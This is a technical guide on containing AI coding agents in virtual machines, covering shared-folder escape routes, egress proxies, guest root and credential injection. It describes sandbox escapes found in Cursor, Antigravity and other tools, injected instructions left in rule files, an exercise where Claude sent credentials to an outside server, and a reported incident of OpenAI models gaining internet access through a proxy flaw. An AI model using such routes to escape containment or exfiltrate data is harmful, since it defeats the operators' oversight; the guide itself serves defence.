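A correctly limited share still lets the agent change the project, and a project folder contains many files that can start programs. An editor's task file lists commands to run, Git's settings can name helper programs, and a Python project often has its own copy of the interpreter. The share permits the agent to change any of these files. When a program on the host uses the changed file, perhaps days later, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox.

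*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Four took this delayed route. In one, the agent altered a project's Python interpreter, and Cursor's Python extension later ran it outside the sandbox. In another, Antigravity's host side ran a task file the agent had written. The other three relied on a sandbox profile that allowed anything it did not list, an allowlist that approved commands by name without checking their arguments, and access to the Docker socket.

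These were the tools' built-in sandboxes, not VMs, but a VM with a writable shared folder has the same weakness because the altered file also ends up on the host. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that tracks what happens to files an agent has written. However, Cursor fixed all three delayed routes found in its editor, so their findings have support from outside the company.

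Google accepted the Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, reasoning that an attacker has to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing injected instructions. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because people routinely use coding agents on repositories that strangers wrote.

An agent in a VM could leave instructions, rather than code, in a shared folder for an agent that the developer later runs directly on the host. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any instruction injected into a rule file or saved memory every time it starts.

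Asking the user whether to trust a folder doesn't prevent this, because developers have usually trusted their own project long before an agent changes its settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before showing its trust prompt. In the most direct case, a settings file in a cloned repository could run a command as soon as the developer started Claude Code there. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer, which helps with newly downloaded repositories.

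### A live mount or a copied clone

The developer can give the agent its own clone of the repository inside the VM instead of a writable shared folder (a live mount). The agent commits its work there, and the developer copies the commits to the host, reads them as a patch and merges what they want to keep.

*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes such a setup for a single developer's laptop. The host mounts the agent's home folder read-only. At the end of the day, the developer fetches the agent's commits into a separate group of branches and decides what to do with each one. The read-only mount and manual fetch replaced a writable mount and a script that checked incoming changes.

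| | Live mount | Copied clone |
|---|---|---|
| When changes reach the developer's own folder | Immediately | When the developer merges them |
| Files that Git doesn't track, such as local passwords | The agent can read and change them | They stay on the host unless someone copies them |
| Git's local settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) | The agent can usually change them | A fetch does not transfer them |
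| If the agent deletes everything | The developer may lose uncommitted work and local history | The developer loses only the agent's copy |
| If both edit the same file | One may overwrite the other | Git reports a conflict when merging |

The developer should only fetch from the agent's copy, not open it in an editor or run other Git commands inside it, since these may use settings that the agent wrote. After the merge, editor tasks and build scripts in the patch can run on the host, so the reviewer should read changes to those files first. Running the tests in the VM before merging also keeps new code off the host until someone has read it. A reviewer can still miss a malicious line in a patch of several thousand lines, so it helps to give the agent smaller tasks.

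The clone slows the developer down, because they can't watch the agent's edits appear in their own editor and have to commit and transfer their own changes before the agent sees them. Live mounts also have problems. Prasakis tested whether a program in the guest is notified when someone edits a shared file on the host, and none of the five working sandboxes passed. A development server in the guest that reloads the page after each edit may therefore miss the developer's changes. In two of the five, file permissions also did not carry over correctly between host and guest.

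The clone is worth the extra work when an agent runs unattended or on a stranger's project. A live mount is easier to justify if the developer is watching, the folder contains no secrets and a recent copy of the work exists elsewhere.

### Ports and the clipboard

To view a website the agent is building, the developer's browser must connect to a server in the guest. Port forwarding makes that server available at an address on the host, usually `localhost`. SideKernel forwards every new port automatically, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could use this to offer malicious services to the host. For instance, the agent could listen on the port a local program normally uses for its database and receive the password when the program connects. Browsers also share cookies between all ports on `localhost`, so a page from the guest might receive the login cookie of another project.

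It's safer to forward one port at a time from the host, make it available only to the host, and open it in a separate browser profile. Docker Sandboxes can add a port while the sandbox is running. Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru need the list of ports before they start, so a developer who forgets one has to restart the sandbox.

If the guest can read the host's clipboard at any time, it can collect a password that the developer copied for an unrelated website. If it can write to the clipboard, it can replace a command that the developer is about to paste into a terminal on the host. It is safer to send text or images to the guest only when the user pastes them, and to block the guest from writing to the clipboard. The developer then has to save the agent's output to a file or copy it from the terminal window by hand. Only SideKernel passed both of Prasakis's tests, for pasting images into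 the sandbox and copying text out of it, so users of the other tested products already do without at least one of these features.

### The SSH agent

An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small program that holds a developer's private keys and uses them to log in to servers. Many developers forward it into their VMs so that Git can push to GitHub without a copy of the key in the guest.

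SSH agent forwarding keeps the key file out of the guest but still lets the guest use the key. While the connection is open, an attacker with root in the guest can use the SSH agent to log in to any server that accepts one of its keys, which could include a production server. On GitHub, a developer's personal key usually works for every repository they can write to, so the attacker could also change unrelated projects.

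The safest choice is not to forward the SSH agent, and to push from the host after reviewing the patch. This works well with a copied clone but prevents the AI agent from opening a pull request by itself. If the AI agent has to push, a separate key that works for only one repository limits the damage, though someone has to create one for each project. OpenSSH can also ask the user to confirm each use of a key, but the prompt doesn't reliably show what the guest is using the key for, so a developer expecting a routine push could approve something else.

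### Editors and tools on the host

Opening a live mount in an ordinary editor on the host exposes the editor's extensions to every file the agent has changed, as in Pillar's findings. Visual Studio Code has a restricted mode that turns off tasks, debugging and many extensions for folders the user doesn't trust. This makes reading the code much safer, but it also removes features the developer relies on to write code.

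Many editors can instead run their extensions inside the VM and show only the window on the host. The extensions then have only the guest's privileges. But the part of the editor on the host still responds to messages from the guest, and a hostile guest can look for faults in it or misuse its features. An editor that runs entirely in the guest's terminal avoids most of this risk, but its interface is less convenient.

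Agents also use tools through MCP, a common standard that lets a model call other programs. A local MCP server might search a database or control a browser. Anthropic first ran these servers inside Cowork's VM, then moved them to the host because they were hard to audit in the VM, they tended to break when it was updated, and some needed access to other programs on the host. According to Anthropic, they run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

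The VM restricts the agent but not the tools it calls on the host. A tool server that can run any command or open any file gives the guest the user's full access to the host. Developers should keep tools in the guest where they can and limit the rest to narrow functions, such as read-only queries on one test database. This takes longer to set up than a ready-made server, and the agent will sometimes lack a function it needs.

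### Checking the guest image at boot

A VM's kernel and system files are stored on the host as ordinary files, called the guest image. The hypervisor boots whatever the image contains, so an attacker who alters the image controls the guest from the moment it starts. Any program in the guest may then have been tampered with, including the tools a developer would use to inspect it.

An attacker can alter a VM image before the developer downloads it, and a share that is too wide may let the agent change the image of its own VM. Even an attacker who is already on the host could gain from altering the guest if it later receives credentials or source code that the attacker could not otherwise reach. These cases are exceptions to the argument that anyone who can alter the image can already run code on the host, and so has no need to attack the guest. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rejecting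 a report by the security company Armadin about Cowork on Windows, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

To prevent this, the host should check the image against a known cryptographic hash or verify the publisher's digital signature. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. SideKernel pins the expected SHA-256 hashes of its kernel and base filesystem. A check made only at download misses any later change, so the host has to repeat it at every boot. The host also has to store the expected hash where the guest can't change it, and prevent changes to the image between the check and boot.

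SideKernel lets the user install packages in the guest, then run a command that saves the modified system for all future sandboxes. The saved system is harder to verify because no publisher can supply a hash for it, and an agent with guest root could run the same command to preserve a backdoor. It is safer to start each session from the verified base and install extra tools from a list kept on the host. This makes the first start slower, and the developer has to update the list whenever the project needs a new tool.

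## Placing the network proxy inside or outside the virtual machine

Even a VM with a verified image and a single shared folder usually needs a network connection, because the agent has to contact its model, download packages and fetch code from GitHub. An attacker can use the same connection to send the project's files to anyone on the internet without escaping the VM, as Tuttle stresses in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026). Tuttle writes for Vercel, whose own sandbox includes a network firewall.

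The model's caution is a poor substitute for a network control. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences are meant to catch instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment, such as a block on the outgoing request, would have stopped the theft.

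### Asking programs to use a proxy and forcing them to

An egress proxy is a program that makes outgoing connections on behalf of other programs. A program in the sandbox connects to the proxy and names the server to reach. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist, then either refuses the request or connects to the server and passes data back and forth. It can also log each request. Nearly all websites use encrypted connections, so the proxy normally can't read the data it passes on.

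Most software reads the proxy's address from two environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but programs don't have to use them. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, most common tools do, including curl, pip, npm and git, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them unless the developer turns on a setting available from version 24. A program that ignores the variables, as a malicious package might to evade the proxy, tries to connect directly. If the sandbox has an ordinary network connection, the attempt succeeds, and the proxy can't block or log it.

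shed's *Egress Control*, the documentation for a microVM sandbox tool, warns that a proxy of this kind is "NOT a security boundary". shed runs its proxy on the host, where guest root can't alter it, but the guest keeps a direct route to the internet. The developers recommend the proxy only as a guardrail for a trusted team. Moving a proxy out of the guest therefore achieves little unless the guest has to use it.

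To force programs through a proxy, the operator has to remove every other way out. In Anthropic's guide, the agent's container starts with no network and a single socket file that leads to a proxy on the host. A VM has no external network card and instead uses vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. A program that ignores the proxy settings then gets an error instead of a connection. Docker users can get a similar result with an internal network, which has no route to the outside. The agent's container joins only that network, while the proxy's container also joins an ordinary one.

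This breaks any program that can't use a proxy, so some sandboxes add a transparent proxy. The network redirects each outgoing connection to it, so the program needs no settings. Docker Sandboxes use both kinds, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. Programs that follow the settings connect to an ordinary forward proxy, and all other outgoing TCP connections go through a transparent one. Both apply the same network policy, but only the forward proxy adds credentials to requests. A program that ignores the settings may therefore reach an AI service but fail to log in.

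E2B's *Bring your own proxy (BYOP)* describes a cloud version, still in private beta, in which customers route a sandbox's TCP connections through a proxy they run. This setup needs no software or configuration inside the sandbox, so an attacker there has none to change.

### What guest root can do to a proxy in the same guest

Many developers control the network with ordinary Linux tools and a restricted account. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* (2026), a developer uses the proxy Squid and the Linux firewall nftables to control a VM's traffic on a Mac. The agent runs under an account with only the permissions it needs. ccvm's *Egress control* describes a firewall inside the VM. A root service installs the rules so the agent doesn't have to, and the host looks up the addresses of the allowed sites at launch.

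Suppose Squid runs in the guest under its own account, the agent runs under another, and the firewall lets only Squid's account open outside connections. An attacker who controls the agent's account then has few options. The firewall blocks direct connections, Squid refuses connections to any server not on its list, and file permissions protect Squid's settings and keys.

Root access in the guest removes all of these obstacles. The proxy is an ordinary process, so root can stop it or restart it with a different allowlist. The firewall rules are in the guest kernel, and root can delete them with the same tool that created them. Root can also read the memory of any process, which exposes the keys the proxy is using and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the contents of every request. Root can read any key file on disk too, and encrypting the file doesn't help because the proxy has to hold the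 decrypted key in memory to use it.

Adding more defences inside the guest does not solve this. Root can stop a watchdog that restores deleted rules, and it also controls the guest kernel that enforces any other restriction.

Docker Sandboxes give the agent root from the start. The security company Pluto Security found that Anthropic's Managed Agents, a cloud service, also ran the agent as root by design in April 2026 and relied on gVisor to contain it. In either product, a firewall that the agent could edit as root would be useless. Withholding root makes a firewall inside the virtual machine more useful, but a kernel flaw can still give an attacker root, as it did in the SharedRoot demonstration.

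SideKernel has a network switch that the agent can operate from inside the guest. Turning it on blocks everything except Anthropic's API, and turning it off requires the user's approval. According to Prasakis, a program in the guest and the VMM on the host coordinate the switch. The block can stop a process with root access in the guest only if the VMM enforces it. The switch is also less precise than an allowlist, which the other four products Prasakis tested could all apply.

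Running the proxy in its own container is safer than running it in the agent's container, because an attacker with root in the agent's container normally can't stop the proxy or read its keys. But if both containers run in the same virtual machine, a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could give the attacker control of both.

This arrangement is hard to avoid on Macs. Alcatraz's *Network Configuration*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents in containers, explains that container traffic on a Mac doesn't pass through the macOS kernel's network interfaces. Docker Desktop handles it in a separate program. Alcatraz therefore puts its firewall rules inside the Linux VM that runs the containers. This protects the rules from the agent's container but not from someone who has become root in the VM.

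### Closing every other route

An attacker with root access in the guest can't alter a proxy that runs outside it. They can send any packet through the VM's network card, but software on the host decides where the packet goes. Tuttle gives this as the reason Vercel runs its firewall on the host. The firewall still has to cover every kind of traffic, because data can bypass the proxy through any route the firewall misses.

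DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, is an easily overlooked way for data to leak. Each lookup sends text out of the sandbox, and the server that answers may have to pass that text on to whoever runs the domain. According to Tuttle, leaving a DNS server available in an otherwise disconnected sandbox can defeat containment. Docker and Vercel both apply their network policies to lookups as well as connections. If every program in a guest uses a forward proxy, the guest does not need DNS, because the proxy looks up the names.

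IPv6 creates another gap. Many networks carry it alongside IPv4, and some Linux firewall tools keep separate rules for the two, so an operator can block all IPv4 traffic and still leave IPv6 open. Unless the project needs IPv6, the simplest solution is to disable it on the sandbox network. The operator should do this on the host, because an agent with root in the guest can reverse any setting made there.

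Many proxies handle only TCP, so other protocols need their own rules. UDP carries DNS, video calls and some newer web traffic. In Alcatraz, UDP still goes out directly when the optional TCP proxy is on. Docker disables outgoing UDP by default and blocks ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses. An agent seldom needs either, so blocking them causes few problems.

Cloud providers usually run a metadata service that a rented server can reach at a fixed internal address, often 169.254.169.254. Programs on the server can get its settings from this service and, in many cases, temporary credentials to the owner's cloud account. An agent that can reach the service may obtain the server's permissions without finding a key on disk. The operator should block this address for the agent and give the agent's cloud account as few permissions as possible, as Anthropic's guide also advises.

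An agent could also attack machines on the local network, such as office databases, printers and other developers' computers, some of which accept any connection from inside the building. Alcatraz blocks the local network by default but leaves the internet open, which protects those machines but doesn't stop an agent from sending the project's files out. Docker keeps sandboxes off the host's network and prevents them from connecting directly to one another.

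An outside proxy can also let the guest reach destinations that the operator has blocked. The proxy makes connections at the guest's request, and it usually runs where it can reach the local network, the metadata service and other programs on the host. A harmless-looking name can resolve to an internal address, so the proxy should check the resolved address as well as the name, then connect to that same address. Vercel's firewall applies rules for both names and address ranges.

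The proxy also has to block traffic when something goes wrong. Connections should fail if the proxy crashes or its allowlist is empty, but sandboxes differ on how they treat an empty list. In ccvm, the list is empty by default and this leaves the network fully open, so a user who deletes the last entry to cut the agent off would instead give it unrestricted access.

Some of an agent's requests start outside the VM. In *Agent reaches the internet from outside the remote VM*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that the VM's filter had no effect on the editor's web search, page fetching and MCP tools because they all made their requests from elsewhere. Cowork's web search is similarly exempt from its network controls. Anthropic documents this exemption, but Pluto Security considers it easy to miss. A search query can send private data out, so Pluto recommends that administrators turn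 web search off unless an approved task requires it.

### What an attacker can take under each arrangement

The table shows what an attacker can obtain in each position. "Project files" means the attacker can send them to a server that is not on the allowlist. "Keys" means copies of the credentials the proxy holds. "Code on the host" means code with enough privileges to control the VMs and any proxy there. The table assumes that the operator has closed the other routes, shares only the project folder with the guest and runs a proxy without exploitable flaws.

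| Attacker's position | No proxy | Proxy in the same guest | Proxy in a second container on the guest's kernel | Proxy on the host | Proxy in a separate gateway VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user in the guest | Project files | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Guest root | Project files | Project files and keys | Project files and keys | Nothing | Nothing |
| Code on the host | Project files and the host's data | Project files, keys and the host's data | Project files, keys and the host's data | Project files, keys and the host's data | Project files, keys and the host's data |

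Without a proxy, the agent's keys usually have to be in the guest, where an attacker can take them. With the proxy outside the virtual machine, an attacker with root in the guest can still destroy the project, send data to destinations on the allowlist and make requests that use the proxy's keys.

A proxy inside the virtual machine protects its keys and allowlist only while the attacker lacks root there. If the agent has `sudo`, storing keys in that proxy is no safer than giving them to the agent. A proxy outside keeps both out of reach of an attacker confined to the virtual machine, even one with root, so it is the better choice for running untrusted code.

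An attacker who controls the host can read the memory and disk of every VM it runs, so no placement of the proxy on that machine protects against them. Running the proxy on a different machine would keep its keys from the attacker but would not protect the project files or the host's own data.

An operator can also safely change rules enforced outside the guest during a session. Vercel lets an operator replace a running sandbox's network policy. The operator could allow access to a package registry during installation and remove it before the tests start, and code that gains root during the tests couldn't restore that access.

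### What a proxy inside the guest adds

To the host, all of a VM's traffic appears to come from one source. A proxy on the host can record that the VM contacted GitHub but usually can't determine whether Git or a test script made the connection. A proxy in the guest can query the guest kernel to find out which process opened the connection and which account that process runs under.

This allows separate rules for different programs. Git could have access to GitHub while the test runner has no network access. According to a promotional article by NVIDIA, its agent sandbox OpenShell has rules of this kind and logs the program, destination, port and reason for each refused connection. After an incident, an investigator could use such a log to identify the package that tried to send data out. However, the rules identify only the program, so an agent allowed to run Git can still use Git's access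 for another purpose.

A proxy inside the virtual machine is also enough for an agent that has no root access and no way to get it. It would stop an overeager agent from uploading a file to an unapproved site, or an installation script that simply sends whatever it finds to the attacker's server.

Anthropic put one proxy inside Cowork's VM to check requests to its own API. A proxy there could distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program, which Anthropic's servers could not do. This explains why Anthropic did not run the check on its servers, but it is a weaker argument against running it on the host. The host also has a record of which VM each connection came from, and it could have kept the check where root in the VM could not reach it.

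The two placements work well together. When a package installer requests a file, the inner proxy identifies the program and checks whether it may use the network. It then passes the request to the outer proxy, which checks the destination against its own allowlist and adds a credential if needed. The inner proxy should hold no keys, and the guest should have no route to the network except through the outer proxy.

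If an attacker gains root access in the guest, they can disable the inner proxy or make it report the wrong program, but the outer allowlist stays in force. The outer proxy should therefore never grant extra access based on a label from the guest. It should also keep its own log, because a connection that appears there but not in the inner log is a sign that something in the guest has interfered with the inner proxy.

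Running proxies both inside and outside the virtual machine adds administrative work. A developer who needs a new package source may have to add it in two places, and an unexplained connection error could come from either proxy. For one developer with a short allowlist, the outer proxy alone is often enough. A second proxy is more useful to a team that has to investigate incidents or run many different tools in one guest.

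### Filtering by name or reading encrypted traffic

A proxy can filter encrypted traffic without decrypting it. TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, normally starts with an unencrypted message that contains the name of the requested site. Vercel's firewall checks this name before contacting the server, then passes allowed connections through without decrypting them. A forward proxy doesn't need the TLS message, because the program gives it the name directly.

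This method relies on a name supplied by the program in the sandbox. Many unrelated sites share servers, so a connection that carries an allowed name may reach a different site. Anthropic warns of this in the description of its open-source sandbox runtime, which does not decrypt traffic by default. Names also give only coarse control. If GitHub is on the allowlist, a proxy that reads only names can't distinguish downloading the developer's project from uploading to a stranger's repository.

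A decrypting proxy can make that distinction. It presents the program with its own certificate in place of the website's, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs accept the substitute only if they trust the certificate authority (CA) that issued it, so the operator must add the proxy's CA to the guest's list of trusted authorities. The proxy can then allow some web addresses on a site and refuse others, or permit downloads but not uploads. It can also record what the agent sent.

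Decryption causes compatibility problems. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities, and others accept only a particular certificate, so each may need a separate setting or an exception. The proxy also can't read traffic encrypted with other protocols, such as Git over SSH. A developer may have to switch the project from SSH to HTTPS before the proxy can apply detailed rules to its Git traffic.

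A decrypting proxy is also a more valuable target, because it handles source code, conversations with the model and login tokens in readable form. Anyone who steals the CA's private key can impersonate websites to every machine that trusts that CA. The operator should therefore install the CA certificate only in the guest, never in the developer's own browser or operating system. Vercel creates a separate CA for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

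Keeping such a proxy out of the guest also protects the key and the decrypted traffic. In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the proxy runs on the host and the agent's container holds only substitute tokens. An attacker who takes over the container gets tokens that work only through the proxy.

Operators can choose which traffic to decrypt. Pluto Security reports that Anthropic's Managed Agents inspect all outgoing traffic, while Vercel decrypts only connections to sites whose rules require it. Selective decryption is the more practical choice for most developers, because a name check is usually enough for a site that only serves documentation. Sites that accept uploads, such as GitHub, often need closer inspection. The operator can also avoid decryption for some services. In Anthropic's guide, the agent can send model requests to the proxy unencrypted over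 their private connection, and the proxy encrypts them before they go out.

### The proxy as attack surface

An outside proxy has to process whatever the guest sends, including deliberately malformed requests. Even a simple proxy parses names and connection requests, and one that decrypts traffic also parses certificates and complete web requests. A flaw in the parsing code could let the guest run commands in the proxy's process. OpenAI (2026) says that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, its models gained internet access through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy.

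Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. The proxy allowed a harmful request to an approved site, though this did not give anyone control of the host. The failure still supports Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests established programs such as Envoy, Squid and mitmproxy, which have had far more users and testing than a new proxy would.

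If an attacker takes over a proxy on the host, the damage depends on the account it runs under. If that is the developer's own account, the attacker gets the proxy's keys, the developer's other files and an open route out for the project files. The "Nothing" entry in the table's host column should then be replaced with all three. Running the proxy under a separate account with no access to the developer's home folder would limit the loss mostly to the keys and the project files. On Linux, the operator can confine the proxy further with a container and a seccomp filter, although an attacker could still get past both through a flaw in the host's kernel.

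Other host programs that serve the guest need the same care. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44470*, the service that managed Cowork's VM on Windows failed to check a directory properly in versions before 1.3834.0. The service ran as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful Windows accounts, which makes any mistake more dangerous. A proxy does not need such broad privileges.

### Armadin's report on Cowork for Windows

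Armadin published a report on the same Windows service on 1 July 2026. As on the Mac, Cowork ran its commands in a VM under unprivileged accounts, and a proxy allowed only listed domains. According to SiliconANGLE, Armadin's researchers ran commands as root in the VM, removed the domain restrictions and sent the VM's password file to an outside server. This was possible because the service that passes commands to the VM relied on the program calling it to respect the limits on accounts and destinations.

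Armadin tested Claude Desktop 1.9255.2.0, which is newer than the version that fixed CVE-2026-44470. Armadin had first reported the problem on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that the problem did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

That objection is sound about the host's data. The attack started on Windows and went into the VM, so the attacker could already read the user's files and try to send them out from Windows. SiliconANGLE called it a "full sandbox escape" in its headline, but the researchers escaped from a restricted session into the rest of the VM, not from the VM to Windows. The attack is therefore not evidence that a hostile agent inside the VM could have taken over the computer or removed the network restrictions.

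The objection is less convincing for a company that monitors its employees' computers. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on Windows can't inspect processes inside the VM. An intruder could therefore work unseen inside the VM, with root access and an unrestricted network connection. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. Armadin recommends that organisations which don't need Cowork uninstall Claude Desktop.

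The case also shows that the proxy's settings need as much protection as the proxy itself. A host service should store the allowlist and refuse any request to widen it unless an administrator has approved the change. This would have kept the restrictions in place against an intruder with only an ordinary Windows account, but not against one with full administrator rights, who could have replaced the service however it was designed.

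### Moving the proxy into a gateway VM

A gateway VM is a second virtual machine that runs only the proxy. The agent's VM can connect only to the gateway, and only the gateway can connect to the internet. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the proxy gains control of the gateway. They can take its keys and send out the project files, but they still have to escape the VM to reach the host's data. That extra barrier is the main advantage over running the proxy on the host.

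The barrier is incomplete because the host still carries packets between the two VMs. A flaw in the host's network code, such as PwnEscape, might let an attacker reach the host without exploiting the proxy. The gateway also has its own kernel and software to update. It should have no shared folders, no development tools and no port open to the agent's VM except the proxy's.

One gateway can serve several agents, which saves memory and keeps the allowlist in one place. But an attacker who takes over the gateway gets the keys for all of those agents. One developer's agents can reasonably share a gateway, but different customers' agents should not.

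Operators who run agents in the cloud can build much the same arrangement with their provider's network tools. In Anthropic's guide, the agents' containers run in a private network with no direct internet connection, and a cloud firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. If the proxy runs on a separate server, a flaw in it doesn't directly expose the agents' host, and an attacker who takes over that host doesn't get the proxy's stored keys.

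On a laptop, a well-tested proxy running under its own restricted account is usually enough if the agent's VM has no other route to the network. A gateway VM is worth the extra maintenance if the proxy decrypts traffic or holds keys for important systems, or if the host stores data the developer can't risk losing. A service that runs many customers' agents should keep the proxy off the host that runs them, because a flaw there could expose every customer on the machine.

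## Keeping credentials out of reach and limiting what allowed destinations receive

A proxy outside the guest can also add secret keys to the requests that need them, so the guest never holds the keys. An attacker with guest root can still misuse the keys through the proxy and leak data to services on the allowlist, so the operator has to limit both kinds of abuse.

### The secrets an agent holds

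| Secret | Where guest root usually finds it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key or login token | An environment variable or the agent's settings folder | Run up charges and use whatever else the account offers |
| Git token | An environment variable, the GitHub CLI's settings or Git's credential store | Read or change every repository the token covers |
| Package registry token | npm's settings file, `.npmrc` | Publish malicious versions of the developer's packages, if the token allows publishing |
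| Cloud keys | `~/.aws/credentials` or the metadata service | Anything the cloud account permits, which may include production databases |

Guest root can still read a key after it is moved from a file to an environment variable. Often the attacker doesn't need root, because the agent's own account must be able to read the keys it uses. E2B named its function for saving a Git login `dangerouslyAuthenticate` and warns that any process in the sandbox can read the saved credentials.

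A product that protects one of these secrets may not protect the others. Red Hat, which helps develop NVIDIA's OpenShell, writes that secrets are never stored inside the sandbox, but describes this protection only for model keys. The setup in NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial for OpenShell copies the user's token from the host into an environment variable in the sandbox. In another NVIDIA tutorial, the user pastes the token into the conversation, which also sends it to the model's provider.

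### One Git push through an injecting proxy

Credential injection means adding a key to a request after it has left the sandbox. Suppose the agent has committed a bug fix and runs `git push`. Git has a harmless placeholder, such as the string `proxy-managed`, instead of a token. A push over HTTPS consists mainly of two requests. The first fetches a list of the branches and commits GitHub already has, and the second uploads the new commits and the name of the branch to update. Git puts the placeholder in the header of each request, where the token would normally go.

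Both requests go to the proxy outside the guest, which has to decrypt them before it can change the headers. The proxy identifies the sandbox from the connection each request arrived on and looks up that sandbox's policy. For a push, it checks the repository and branch against the policy. The branch name is in the body of the second request, so a proxy that reads only headers can't check the branch.

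If the request passes the check, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy, and Git reports a successful push. If the check fails, the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub. The proxy must add the token only to requests for GitHub's addresses. Otherwise the guest could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would deliver the real token there.

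Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a system like this in the cloud version of Claude Code. Git logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential, checks that the push goes to the configured branch and then attaches the real GitHub token. An attacker in the sandbox could steal the proxy credential, but GitHub wouldn't accept it.

### Four ways to set this up

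| | Where the proxy runs | Keys it can add | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deployment guide | Outside the agent's sandbox | Any, if the operator sets them up | Depends on the operator's setup |
| Docker Sandboxes | On the host | Keys for built-in services and ones the user defines | Some logins put the real token in the sandbox |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Outside the VM, on the same machine | Any that the customer's code supplies | Covers web requests only |
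| SideKernel | On the Mac | Claude's login only | A first login made inside the sandbox |

Anthropic's guide gives two methods for services other than the model. One is a decrypting proxy, as in the push above. The other is a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox. The agent calls the tool to push a branch, and the tool contacts GitHub itself, so no proxy has to decrypt the traffic. A tool that can only push one branch is also hard to misuse. However, existing project scripts that call `git push` directly won't work until someone changes them.

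Docker Sandboxes need the least work. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy takes a service's key from the host's keychain (the operating system's password store) and uses it to overwrite the login header on requests to that service's domains. In a test reported by DZone, an agent made authenticated requests throughout a session, although a search of its environment variables found no key. This supports Docker's description, but the search alone can't rule out a copy of the key in a file or in memory.

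Docker documents several exceptions. An agent's configuration can turn on a "passthrough" setting that sends the real login token into the sandbox. With third-party agents, a browser-style login inside the sandbox also stores the real token there. By default, every new sandbox can use a stored key, so an agent that only needs to edit documentation also gets the developer's GitHub access unless the developer limits the key to one sandbox.

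Docker's experimental custom secrets need more care because the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to an approved host, including the body. If that host stores text and lets the sender read it back, as a site with comments does, the guest might recover the key by saving the placeholder there. Docker recommends using its ordinary service keys, which go only into the header, wherever they work.

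On Cloudflare's platform, the customer writes the proxy's rules as short JavaScript functions. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a function that uses each sandbox's identity to look up a different key for it. This is the most flexible of the four designs, but a mistake in the customer's code can give a sandbox the wrong key or allow a request the customer meant to refuse.

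SideKernel takes Claude's login from the macOS Keychain after the user approves. But if the user logs in to Claude for the first time inside the sandbox, the credentials exist in the guest until SideKernel copies them to the Keychain and deletes them, which Prasakis says happens immediately. A hostile process with guest root could copy them before then, and deleting the file would not invalidate the stolen credentials. Logging in on the Mac first avoids this. SideKernel has no store for other secrets, so the user has to either push from the host or put a GitHub token in the guest. Prasakis also says nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

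### Using a key without stealing it

Injection prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. During the session, an attacker in the guest can make any request that the proxy will add a key to. If the proxy adds a GitHub token with broad permissions to every request to GitHub, the attacker can read and change the developer's other private repositories. The damage depends on what the token permits and what the proxy checks.

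If an ordinary personal token, valid for 90 days, is stored in the guest, an attacker who copies it on the first day can use it for up to 90 days, from any computer, on every repository it covers. Deleting the sandbox doesn't end this access, and the developer may not notice the theft. If the proxy instead holds a token that works for one hour and only on the repository the agent is working on, an attacker who gains root ten minutes after the token is issued has 50 minutes to use it on that repository, and only through the proxy.

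The second attacker can still do lasting harm. A malicious commit stays in the repository after the token expires, and if the token allowed the attacker to create a new access key, that key would remain too. The token should have no administrative rights, and a person should review the branch before merging it. If the proxy automatically gets a new token every hour, the attacker can also have access for up to eight hours in an eight-hour session.

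Docker can run `gh auth token` on the host to fetch the developer's GitHub token, and its proxy caches the result for 55 minutes by default. The token itself usually stays valid much longer and covers every repository the developer can access. GitHub App tokens are a better fit because they expire after an hour and the operator can restrict them to chosen repositories, but someone has to set up an app to issue them.

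Personal access tokens limited to one repository take less setup but more upkeep. *6. Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild* (2026), a design decision from a development-container project, notes that even GitHub's fine-grained tokens typically cover several repositories. The project therefore doesn't keep tokens between containers, so developers have to paste them in again after each rebuild. This keeps a compromised session from finding tokens left by other projects, but an attacker can still copy the current token from the container.

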